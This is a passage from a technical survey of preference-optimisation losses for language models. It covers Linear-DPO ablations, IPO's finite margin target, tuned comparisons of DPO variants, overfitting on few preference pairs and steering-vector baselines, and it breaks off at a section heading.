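The most relevant ablation kept the method and changed the curve that sets the weight. The alternative curves came from Diffusion-KTO, a 2024 method for training on images labelled good or bad, and are based on theories of how people value gains and losses. Diffusion-KTO maximises the curve, which it calls a utility, so the curve's slope acts as the gradient weight. Li and colleagues instead use the curve itself as the weight. A "linear utility" would therefore be a linear loss in Diffusion-KTO, but it is a linear weight in Linear-DPO.

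The ablation rescaled each curve to run from 0 at x = −5 to 1 at x = 5 so that the curves would be comparable. Any rising straight line rescaled this way becomes 0.1x + 0.5, so if the runs followed this description, the ablation used a slope of 0.1, half that of the published method. This changes the comparison, because the gentler line stays above the rescaled sigmoid at every z between 0 and 5. At z = 3, it gives a pair almost five times the weight that the sigmoid does.

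| Curve used as the weight | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Kahneman-Tversky, σ(x) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Loss-averse, log σ(x) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Risk-seeking, −log σ(−x) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The linear curve reached the highest PickScore, followed by the sigmoid and then the other two. This supports slower saturation, but only up to a point. A linear loss would weight all pairs equally, and the loss-averse curve comes closest to that. It gives a badly ranked pair 2.5 times the weight of a well-ranked one, compared with 4 times for the linear curve and 23 times for the sigmoid. Yet it scored lower than the sigmoid, which it was meant to improve on. The evidence is modest because Li and colleagues used a subset of the data and reported the best score each curve reached. Their explanation of the ordering also treats positive x as the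 mark of a well-ranked pair, but in the method's own formula it marks a misranked one.

Changing the floor η gave a similar result. A floor of 0.01 worked better than none, but larger floors reduced quality, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. Above the point where the floor takes effect, the loss is exactly linear with slope −η, so raising η makes it more like a linear loss. Too strong a linear tail also did harm on text, where LSC-DPO's sweep on Llama showed a collapse when the average weight stayed near its starting value.

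One experiment compared a frozen reference model with four update speeds. Faster updates, with memories of about 10 and 100 steps (γ = 0.9 and 0.99), did worse than the frozen copy. A memory of 200 steps did best, and increasing it to 1,000 didn't help further. This optimum may be partly noise, since it is odd that 100 steps did worse than no updating while 200 did best. PickScore on SD1.5 was similarly erratic in the sweep over β̄, falling from 0.2164 at 250 to 0.2141 at 500 and then rising to 0.2157 at 1,000.

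### Why the gains cannot be credited to linearity

Linear-DPO's main results combine the linear weight with a moving reference, a new β̄ and a much higher learning rate. Linear-DPO uses AdamW with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times the 10⁻⁸ it cites for existing methods. Adam largely cancels any factor that all pairs share, so removing the multiplier β̄ probably matters less than raising the learning rate, which directly sets how far the model can move at each step.

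The new β̄ may matter even more. They chose 250 for SD1.5 and 500 for the other two models, and give 2,500 as an example of the values behind their complaint. At β̄ = 250, the linear weight reaches its floor at an error margin of 0.0098. At β̄ = 2,500, the log-sigmoid weight at the same margin would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This difference is far larger than any between the two curves at the same β̄, and lowering β̄ in Diffusion-DPO would remove most of it.

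The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Li and colleagues used published checkpoints for the baselines where they could, selected the best checkpoint of their own runs, and tuned β̄ for the two diffusion models on prompts from the test split they later used for evaluation. A cleaner test would train Diffusion-DPO with the same learning rate, β̄ and moving reference, and change only the weight, from a sigmoid to a line of slope 0.2. The utility ablation is closest to this test, but it uses a slope other than 0.2.

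### Different convex shapes, one trade-off

For text, experiments with more careful tuning had already found that loss shape mattered little. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared losses that behave very differently at large margins. Besides the log-sigmoid, hinge and squared losses, they tried the exponential loss e^(−z), whose gradient never reaches zero; a truncated squared loss, which is flat beyond its target; and the Savage loss, σ(−z)². All of these are convex except the Savage loss, which flattens for badly ranked pairs.

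Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with each loss over a wide range of β, for 20,000 steps at two learning rates, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. They used a large preference model as the true standard of quality. As the models moved away from the reference, quality first rose and then fell, as usually happens when training optimises an imperfect proxy for the real goal. The curves of quality against KL divergence looked alike for the different losses, with similar peaks at similar distances from the reference. The exponential loss did slightly better than the others, but this may have been chance.

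On this evidence, the shape of the loss mainly determines which combination of β and training time reaches a given point on the curve. With the log-sigmoid loss, training at β = 0.01 easily moved the model past the peak, while β = 100 kept it too close to the reference model to reach the best quality.

The sweep did not include a purely linear loss, but part of it comes close. At β = 0.01, a hinge is exactly linear until a pair's margin reaches 100 nats. The losses also differed least in how far they drifted when β was small, as expected if all of them were acting almost linearly. A linear loss may therefore be able to reach the same peak quality, though only the learning rate and the stopping point could keep it there.

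The trade-off also depends on where one measures drift. A loss can limit margins only on the training pairs, whereas KL divergence covers everything the model might generate. Tang and colleagues found that margins and KL divergence moved together when β was large, but less closely when β was small and margins grew quickly. They also gave an example where reducing the squared margins increases the KL divergence. So even a loss with a finite target margin does not guarantee that the model stays close to the reference.

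### Eight tuned losses on text

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned eight methods in a common framework for *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026, first released in 2025). Every run started from a model fine-tuned on sample answers. For chat, they then trained the model for one pass over the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of β for each method and usually three or four learning rates. The project used about 651 GPU-days.

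DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, meaning their loss depends on the gap between the scores of two responses. ORPO scores a response by its log-odds, log[π/(1 − π)], instead of comparing it with a reference model. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise methods, which use separate terms to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected response's score, although Cal-DPO also includes a pairwise term. The table gives percentages at each method's best settings. The summarisation scores are win rates against reference summaries, and the maths scores are averages over six benchmarks with checkable answers.

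| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
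| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, no method is clearly better than DPO. SimPO and ORPO score higher on Arena-Hard, but their confidence intervals overlap with DPO's. DPO against IPO is the most direct comparison of loss shape, because both use the same margin and IPO has a linear weight. Their scores differ by at most 0.5 points in every column. Gaikwad's algebraic test puts DPO and IPO in different classes, so two objectives can be mathematically distinct and still train equally good models.

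Tuning β mattered far more than the choice of method. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, eight times the gap between the best and worst methods in the table. Someone comparing methods at default settings could easily have attributed that difference to the loss.

### The best settings were often nearly linear

On Llama 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. In the form of IPO used here, the target margin is 1/(2β), or 500 nats. At a margin of 100 nats, a pair would keep 80% of its starting gradient weight under IPO and 85% under DPO. Unless typical margins were much larger than this, both losses were nearly linear, which would explain why the two methods performed alike.

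In the 2025 version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by proving that as β goes to zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero approach the same direction as DPO's, which is the direction of the linear loss's gradient. For SimPO, this holds only if both methods treat response length in the same way. IPO's distant target may also explain why it did well even though the squared loss failed in the ξ-DPO experiments, where large gaps were pulled back.

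The fully linear limit was not the best setting, however. The search for DPO on Llama 8B included β = 0.001, which is closer to linear, but 0.003 scored best. On maths with Qwen 7B, the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for IPO, which puts IPO's target margin at only 10 nats. The two losses have very different shapes at those settings. At a margin of 20 nats, DPO still pushes the margin up with about a quarter of its starting weight, while IPO pushes it down as hard as it first pushed it up. Yet the scores differed by 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.3 across random seeds.

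In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared algorithms across about 240 controlled training runs on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their ranking changed with model size. The runs included 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each.

### Pairwise and pointwise pushes

The clearest difference in the tuned comparison is between pairwise and pointwise methods. On Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on the chat benchmarks. If the eight methods were ranked at random, the chance of the pairwise methods taking the top four places would be 1 in 70, or 0.014. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

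Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by prompt bias, a tendency to score every response to a given prompt high or low. This bias does not affect pairwise losses, because it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Pointwise losses push the model to remove the bias, which takes up capacity it could have used to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it cannot remove the bias anyway, so the gap should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. They tested this explanation on tiny networks with an artificial bias, and regard it as a hypothesis.

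They also argue that how a method scores a response is secondary, but one of their own experiments counts against this. Replacing DPO's log-ratio with a score derived from forward KL lowered the Qwen 14B maths average from 32.8 to 28.4. Keeping that score but switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss lowered the average by only another 0.9 points.

A linear loss shares properties with both pointwise and pairwise losses. Like a pointwise loss, it ignores the pairing and keeps pushing the scores apart on easy pairs. But like a pairwise loss, it doesn't affect prompt bias, because its pushes on the two scores are equal and opposite.

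## Why few pairs lead to overfitting

In the tuned comparisons, each model was trained once on about 60,000 pairs. With only a few hundred pairs, developers often repeat the data several times, and a large model can fit every label, including those most raters would dispute. The log-sigmoid loss then keeps decreasing as the margins grow, so no finite margin minimizes it.

### One judgement looks like certainty

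Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how the Bradley-Terry model treats unanimous judgements. In that model, no finite reward gap makes a preference certain, so if every rater picks the same response, the best-fitting gap is infinite. With an infinite gap, the formula for π* gives the rejected response a probability of zero at any β. The objective's penalty for drift cannot prevent this because it is finite.

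Small samples of preference judgements are often unanimous even though real preferences rarely are. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, ten raters will all choose the more popular response about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A single judgement is always unanimous, and one time in five it favours the less popular response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that real datasets usually have one judgement per pair, or at most a few, while the model may have billions of parameters.

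The pressure to widen the reward gap grows even before judgements become unanimous, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much to the gap as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Fisch and colleagues also worked out which models minimise the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. These models must give the rejected responses zero probability, but they can give the chosen ones any positive probability, however small. They can therefore give almost all the probability to responses that no rater saw. Beta affects how quickly training approaches such a model, but not which model it approaches.

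Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three responses and one judgement for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO gave A nearly all the probability at every β they tried. They also report that the probability of a response that never wins falls to zero. The dataset printed for that test is probably a misprint, because it contains only A over B and B over A, which cancel out. Responses that never win are common in small datasets. If every response appears in only one pair, half of them never win.

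RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection.

Fitting every label also makes a model look more accurate than it is. If 80% of raters agree on each pair, no model can correctly predict more than 80% of new judgements, even if it fits every training label. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this ceiling for any mix of preferences. Their error bounds for finite datasets apply to models with scores clipped to a fixed range, so they don't cover training with a log-sigmoid loss and no limit on scores.

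### IPO gives the margin a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. It maximises

E[P(y beats y′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the trained model and y′ from the source of the training responses. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model rates them equally, and every rater prefers the first. The optimum gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 52% at τ = 5. DPO would give it 100% in all three cases.

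For training on pairs, this objective becomes the squared loss (m − 1/(2τ))², whose target is z = 1 when β = 2τ. When judgements conflict, the loss is lowest at a compromise, z = 2p − 1, where p is the share of judgements favouring the response.

| Judgements in favour | z under the log-sigmoid loss | z under the squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.6 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.8 |
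| 10 of 10, or 1 of 1 | infinite | 1 |

If the true preference for a response is 80% and the only judgement collected favours that response, the squared loss overshoots by two thirds (1 instead of 0.6), while the log-sigmoid loss overshoots without limit.

IPO is closely related to the linear loss. Multiplying out the square and rescaling gives

−m + τm² + constant,

which is a linear loss plus a squared penalty on the margin. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write IPO in this form. The first term weights all pairs equally, and the second stops each margin at its target.

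A squared loss gives a finite target, and so does the log-sigmoid loss with soft labels, meaning labels that are less than 100% certain. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C-3DPO* that IPO amounts to training on soft labels. With β = τ, IPO's target corresponds to a label that is 62% certain.

With plentiful pairs, the remedy made little practical difference in the tuned comparisons.

### A fixed gap does not fix the probabilities

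IPO limits the margin between two responses but not how far each response's probability moves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the margin unchanged.

Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the reference probabilities are 2% for the chosen response and 1% for the rejected one, and the target requires the chosen response to be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 40% and 2% meet this target, but so do 0.1% and 0.005%. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.02%, which gives a ratio of only 5.) The loss is zero in both cases, even though both responses become more likely in the first and less likely in the second.

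Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum, but only if the training data can include every response the reference model might give. Their appendix shows that leaving out one of three responses creates infinitely many optima. No dataset covers every possible text, so the training algorithm determines which optimum the model reaches.

In the earlier three-response example, where the only pair prefers A to B, gradient descent towards a target margin of 10 nats gives A a probability of 99.3% and the unrated response C 0.7%. The loss would be equally low if the model answered C 99% of the time, as long as A was still 22,000 times as likely as B. Jiang and colleagues therefore add ordinary likelihood training on the reference model's data, which acts like a forward KL penalty.

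The target can also be too low or too high for a particular pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model ranks a pair badly enough, the pair can stay misranked even at zero loss. In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects that IPO pushes near-ties and obvious preferences towards the same margin, which exaggerates the difference in near-ties and understates it in obvious preferences.

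### When the model can fit any set of labels

A linear model shows how each loss behaves when there are few pairs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, note that fine-tuning only a language model's last layer gives such a model. Each margin is then m = v·δ, where v holds the trained weights and δ is the difference between the two responses' features. DPO becomes logistic regression on these differences, and IPO becomes least squares.

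With more features than pairs, the δ vectors are almost always linearly independent. We can then choose a v that gives each pair any margin we like, so the data are separable, even if the labels were assigned at random.

| Loss | Length of v | Direction of v |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | approaches the maximum-margin direction |
| Squared | finite | that of the shortest v that meets every target |
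| Linear, no limit | grows in proportion to the number of steps | average of δ |
| Linear, limited length | set by the limit | average of δ |

These results come from gradient descent started at v = 0. For the squared loss, Ramesh and colleagues give an exact formula, but it requires at least as many pairs as features. With fewer pairs, many weight vectors meet every target, and gradient descent reaches the shortest one.

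*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved the log-sigmoid result. Once every margin is large, each pair's gradient weight is close to e^(−z), so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the update. Training keeps adding their δ vectors to v, which turns v toward the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of v.

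The vector v turns towards this direction very slowly. The remaining error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the error reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t. The loss on held-out pairs can rise even while the direction improves, because a longer v makes the model more confident about the pairs it still gets wrong.

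Soudry and colleagues' theorem depends on the shape of the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result fails when the loss flattens too slowly at large margins. A linear loss never flattens and has no lower bound, so the theorem does not cover it.

Drifting towards the maximum-margin direction is not necessarily harmful. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that classifiers with large margins relative to the length of v tend to do well on new data. But the length of v still grows without limit, and so does the model's confidence.

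### How much of the average is noise

The average of δ also suffers from small samples. Suppose each δ has 1,000 features, made up of a signal of length 1 that all pairs share and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. Averaging n pairs keeps the signal at length 1 and reduces the squared length of the noise from 1,000 to 1000/n. The cosine of the angle between the average and the true signal is therefore about

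1/√(1 + 1000/n).

The cosine is 0.22 with 50 pairs and 0.71 with 1,000, where 1 would be a perfect match. A new pair's score, divided by the length of v, follows a normal distribution whose mean is this cosine and whose standard deviation is 1. The model ranks the pair correctly when the score is positive, which happens 59% of the time with 50 pairs and 76% with 1,000. Even the true direction ranks only 84% of new pairs correctly, because each pair has its own noise.

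This weakness does not show up on the training pairs. With 50 pairs, each pair makes up one fiftieth of the average, so its own noise adds about 20 to its score, while the shared signal adds about 1. Training pairs therefore score about 21 on average, whereas new pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 4.6. The model ranks nearly all the training pairs correctly but gets 41% of new pairs wrong.

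With so few pairs and this kind of noise, changing the loss mainly changes the length of v and hardly improves accuracy on new pairs. Fifty random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each pair mostly affects its own margin. Making all the margins equal therefore requires weighting the pairs nearly equally, which gives a direction close to their average. The squared loss and the maximum-margin direction both get 58% of new pairs right, and at this sample size they almost certainly give the same direction.

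### A bias that more pairs do not remove

When features are correlated, the average points in the wrong direction no matter how many pairs there are. Suppose one feature measures a response's detail and another measures its length. On average, the chosen response is more detailed by 1 and no longer than the rejected one. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8 because longer responses tend to look more detailed.

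The average approaches (1, 0), which gives weight to detail and none to length, and its accuracy never exceeds 84%. The weights (1, −0.8) subtract the part of the apparent detail that comes from length and rank 95% of new pairs correctly. Training with either the log-sigmoid or the squared loss can produce this correction with enough pairs.

The table extends the example to 1,000 features in 500 correlated couples, with signal in only one feature, and compares this case with the earlier one with independent noise. The figures are approximate accuracies on new pairs, after training with the squared loss to convergence without a penalty.

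| Pairs | Average, independent | Squared, independent | Average, correlated | Squared, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| 500 | 72% | 66% | 69% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 76% | about 50% | 73% | about 50% |
| 2,000 | 79% | 72% | 77% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| No limit | 84% | 84% | 84% | 95% |

The average is better than the squared loss at every finite sample size when the noise is independent, because there are no correlations to correct for. The squared loss is much better when the noise is correlated and pairs clearly outnumber features.

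The squared loss has a finite target, but this does not prevent the collapse at 1,000 pairs. When there are exactly as many pairs as features, only one v meets every target, and it must be very long to fit the noise in directions where the pairs barely differ. The training margins are exactly on target, but the margins on new pairs are almost random. Stopping early or penalising the length of v avoids most of this collapse.

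This is a tradeoff between bias and variance, because the average has more bias and the fitted direction varies more from sample to sample. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan described a similar tradeoff in 2002 between naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, and logistic regression. Naive Bayes can approach its final accuracy with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, but its final accuracy is at least as good.

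The logarithmic rate holds only when many features carry signal. In the 1,000-feature example, the total signal is fixed, so even the average needs a number of pairs proportional to the number of features. Whether equal weighting learns quickly in a language model therefore depends on how widely the signal is spread across features, and the choice of loss does not change that spread.

The preference model can also introduce a bias that remains even with unlimited data. Wills and colleagues prove this for preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A larger model does not remove this bias either.

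IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry, but its ranking depends on which responses are compared in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that IPO's optimum scores each response by its average win rate against the sampled responses. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If the three are equally common in the data and the reference model rates them equally, IPO ranks B first, even though a slight majority of raters prefers A to each alternative.

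### Equal weighting needs a limit

A linear loss does not prevent overfitting by itself. The first step points v in the average direction, and later steps only make v longer, faster than the log-sigmoid loss does.

The 50-pair example with independent noise shows how much this matters for early stopping. As v gets longer, the log-sigmoid loss on new pairs falls until the training pairs average about z = 2. It then rises, and by about z = 4 it is back where it started, so the model's predicted probabilities are no better than before training. The earlier formula for margin growth gives the amount of training, kt, needed to reach each point.

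| Gradient weight | Lowest held-out loss, z ≈ 2 | Back to the starting loss, z ≈ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 8.4 | 58 |
| Constant ½, as in a linear loss | 4 | 8 |

With a linear loss, training for twice the optimal length erases all the gain, while with the log-sigmoid loss this takes about seven times the optimal length. Repeated passes over a small dataset can easily push training to twice the optimal length.

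Any advantage of a linear loss on few pairs must therefore come from equal weights together with a limit on how far the model moves. The limit keeps v short enough for the held-out loss to stay low, and equal weights prevent a handful of unusual pairs from determining the direction of v. Those pairs may be labelling errors or the only evidence of something the average misses. IPO's target is one such limit, but it applies only to the training margins. A penalty on the length of v, or a carefully chosen stopping point, also limits the noise that reaches new pairs.

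## What experiments with few preference pairs show

A literature search found no study that varies both the shape of the loss and the number of preference pairs, so the evidence is indirect. Some experiments vary the amount of data but keep the loss fixed. Others compare an averaged direction with a trained one on the same small dataset, but usually also change several other things.

### Sonnets from 65 prompts

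In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response, and the model wrote the rejected one. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

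| Pairs | Distinct prompts | chrF before DPO | Best chrF with DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

The 97 pairs came from sonnets the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning. For the other two rows, Feng and Yang fine-tuned the model on half of the sonnets and built pairs from the other half, with one or five rejected continuations per prompt.

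The gains are tiny, with the best only as large as the standard deviation (0.28) in one fine-tuned model's score when Feng and Yang sampled from it with 20 random seeds. They also tested on only 12 sonnets, and they reported the score from the best epoch, which slightly favours DPO. DPO on the second half of the sonnets raised the score to 41.74, no better than the 41.75 from supervised fine-tuning on all of them.

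Feng and Yang conclude that preference training needs more data and a larger model. Their results on the other task, recognising paraphrased questions, suggest that data was not the only limit, because DPO raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05% even with about 283,000 pairs.

The paper attributes the failure of the 325-pair run to its repeated prompts, but that run also differed from the 65-pair run in two other ways. With batches of 8, one pass over 325 pairs takes 41 steps. The 65-pair run peaked after about 35 steps, so the longer run may have passed its best point before the first test. The extra rejected continuations were probably also harder to tell from Shakespeare's, because the larger set used the top five candidates for each prompt and the smaller one used the lowest-scoring candidate.

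### Why distinct prompts count for more than pairs

Even so, there is a good statistical reason to expect little from extra pairs on the same prompts. All five pairs for a prompt share one chosen response, so whatever is peculiar to that response appears in all five. Suppose that half of the noise in a pair's feature difference δ comes from the chosen response and half from the rejected one. The variance of the noise in the average, relative to that of a single pair, is then

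0.5/65 + 0.5/325 = 1/108.

The 325 pairs are therefore worth about 108 independent ones. Even with unlimited rejected responses per prompt, the 65 prompts would be worth only 130. Both figures are overestimates, because one model's rejected answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and independent noise, the average ranks about 60% of new pairs correctly with 65 independent pairs, 62% with 108, and 69% with 325.

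When a prompt appears in several pairs, training also raises the probability of the same chosen texts repeatedly, most strongly under a linear loss. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs for its prompt would remove this imbalance under any loss.

Feng and Yang found a similar benefit from more varied data in supervised training. With about 15 minutes of training, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.2, while ten passes over a tenth of the data gave 82.3.

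### When the chosen response gains probability

Dataset size can also change whether training makes the chosen response more or less likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the number of prompts in a toy problem and trained with IPO, whose loss is quadratic. With few prompts relative to the model's capacity, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With many prompts, both could become less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the data.

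A likely reason is that when there are few prompts, a model with spare capacity can adjust its answer to each one separately. With more prompts, the adjustments have to share parameters, so lowering the probability of one response also lowers the probability of similar responses.

In full-sized models, the number of prompts was not the only influence on whether chosen responses gained probability. Tajwar and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both lost probability when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability. They suggest that UltraFeedback's paired responses differ more from each other, since they often come from models of different ability, and that this lets a large enough model raise the probability of one while lowering that of the other.

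When a model is trained on few preference pairs, the chosen responses in the training data may become more likely only because the model has memorised them. If they become less likely even though a small dataset is easier to memorise, that is a stronger warning than it would be with a large dataset.

### Averaging as a way to steer

Steering vectors allow a more direct comparison between averaging and log-sigmoid training. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations at one layer while it generates text, and the model's parameters stay fixed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the vector has only about 2,000 entries, so researchers often fit it to a hundred examples or fewer.

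The simplest recipe takes the activations h⁺ for responses that show the desired behaviour and h⁻ for responses that don't, and averages the differences. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this mean difference is the vector v that minimises

E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖².

The proof sets the gradient, 2v − 2E[h⁺ − h⁻], to zero. Multiplying out the square also reveals a linear loss. With μ for the mean difference, half of the squared error equals

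−v·μ + ½‖v‖² + constant.

This is van Rooyen and colleagues' penalised linear loss, with a penalty strength of 1. The squared error measures distance between activations, so the theorem does not guarantee that the mean difference produces the best text.

Im and Li compared the mean difference between h⁺ and h⁻ with a vector from a classifier trained with a log-sigmoid loss to separate the two. If the classifier's weights start at zero, they first move along the mean difference, as in DPO with fixed features, but can change direction later. Im and Li expect this change especially when there are few examples.

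Both vectors were tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours such as refusal and wealth-seeking. The model gave the desired answer 75% of the time on average with the mean-difference vector and 57% with the classifier's vector. Much of this gap may come from the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. In the plotted case, the two directions were similar but the classifier's vector was much shorter, and each vector was multiplied by at most 3, which may not have made up the difference.

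The mean difference did less well in the other tests. In open-ended answers, the classifier's vector had the larger effect on three of the seven behaviours and on average (1.65 points against 1.09 on a ten-point scale). On questions that the model already tended to answer as desired, the classifier's vector raised the probability of the desired answer by 1 to 12 percentage points. The mean difference lowered it for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 points, probably because a long vector overshoots when the activations are already in the right place.

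Averaging works best when the pairs agree. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more effective when the activation differences in the training set have a higher cosine similarity, meaning that they point in similar directions. A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the differences have equal length and an average cosine of c with each other, the average of n of them has a cosine with the true shared direction of about

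√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

With 50 pairs, this is 0.92 at c = 0.1 but only 0.22 at c = 0.001, the level of agreement in the earlier example with 1,000 features. Developers can measure c before training, and it is a better guide to whether 50 pairs are enough than the count alone.

### AxBench: 72 pairs per concept

The AxBench benchmark tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as apple trees, in its answers. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for 500 concepts in each of four settings, with 72 pairs per concept. In each pair, only the chosen response includes the concept. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the table gives the combined score.

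| Method | Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Likelihood of chosen responses | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting, no vector | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

BiPO uses DPO's loss to train a steering vector in both directions, so that adding the vector favours one response and subtracting it favours the other. Wu and colleagues' RePS also trains in both directions but uses no reference model. Averaging beat BiPO in two of four settings and roughly tied with it in the other two. RePS scored 2.5 to 4 times as high as averaging.

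BiPO and RePS both use a log-sigmoid loss, so its shape alone cannot explain why RePS does so much better than BiPO. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO does worse because it uses a reference model. Judging by the formulas, another possible reason is that RePS uses per-token log-probabilities and multiplies the chosen response's by a factor β⁺. This factor is the number of nats by which the rejected response's log-probability exceeds the chosen response's under the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger.

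Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the rejected one −50 nats and the chosen one −100. Then β⁺ is 50, and the argument of the log-sigmoid starts at

50 × (−1) − (−0.5) = −49.5.

The gradient weight there is almost exactly 1. If the rejected response's probability stays the same, the weight falls to ½ only when the average token of the chosen response reaches a probability of about 99%. On such a pair, RePS behaves like a linear loss for nearly the whole run, and it pushes the chosen response up 50 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. That is close to ordinary likelihood training, which would explain why likelihood training alone scores so close to RePS in the table.

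The comparison with averaging is also uneven. Wu and colleagues took the averaging scores from the original AxBench paper, where the examples with and without the concept answered different instructions, so differences in topic added noise to the average. Wu and colleagues gave each trained method 72 tuning runs and randomly varied the vector's strength during training.

Training with random strengths instead of one fixed strength raised scores much more than changing the loss did. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), likelihood-trained vectors scored 0.072 on the 2B model and 0.024 on the 9B model with a fixed strength, compared with 0.663 and 0.788 with random strengths. Switching from likelihood training to RePS added only about 0.1 in the same two settings.

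### Averaged vectors against DPO on 100 pairs

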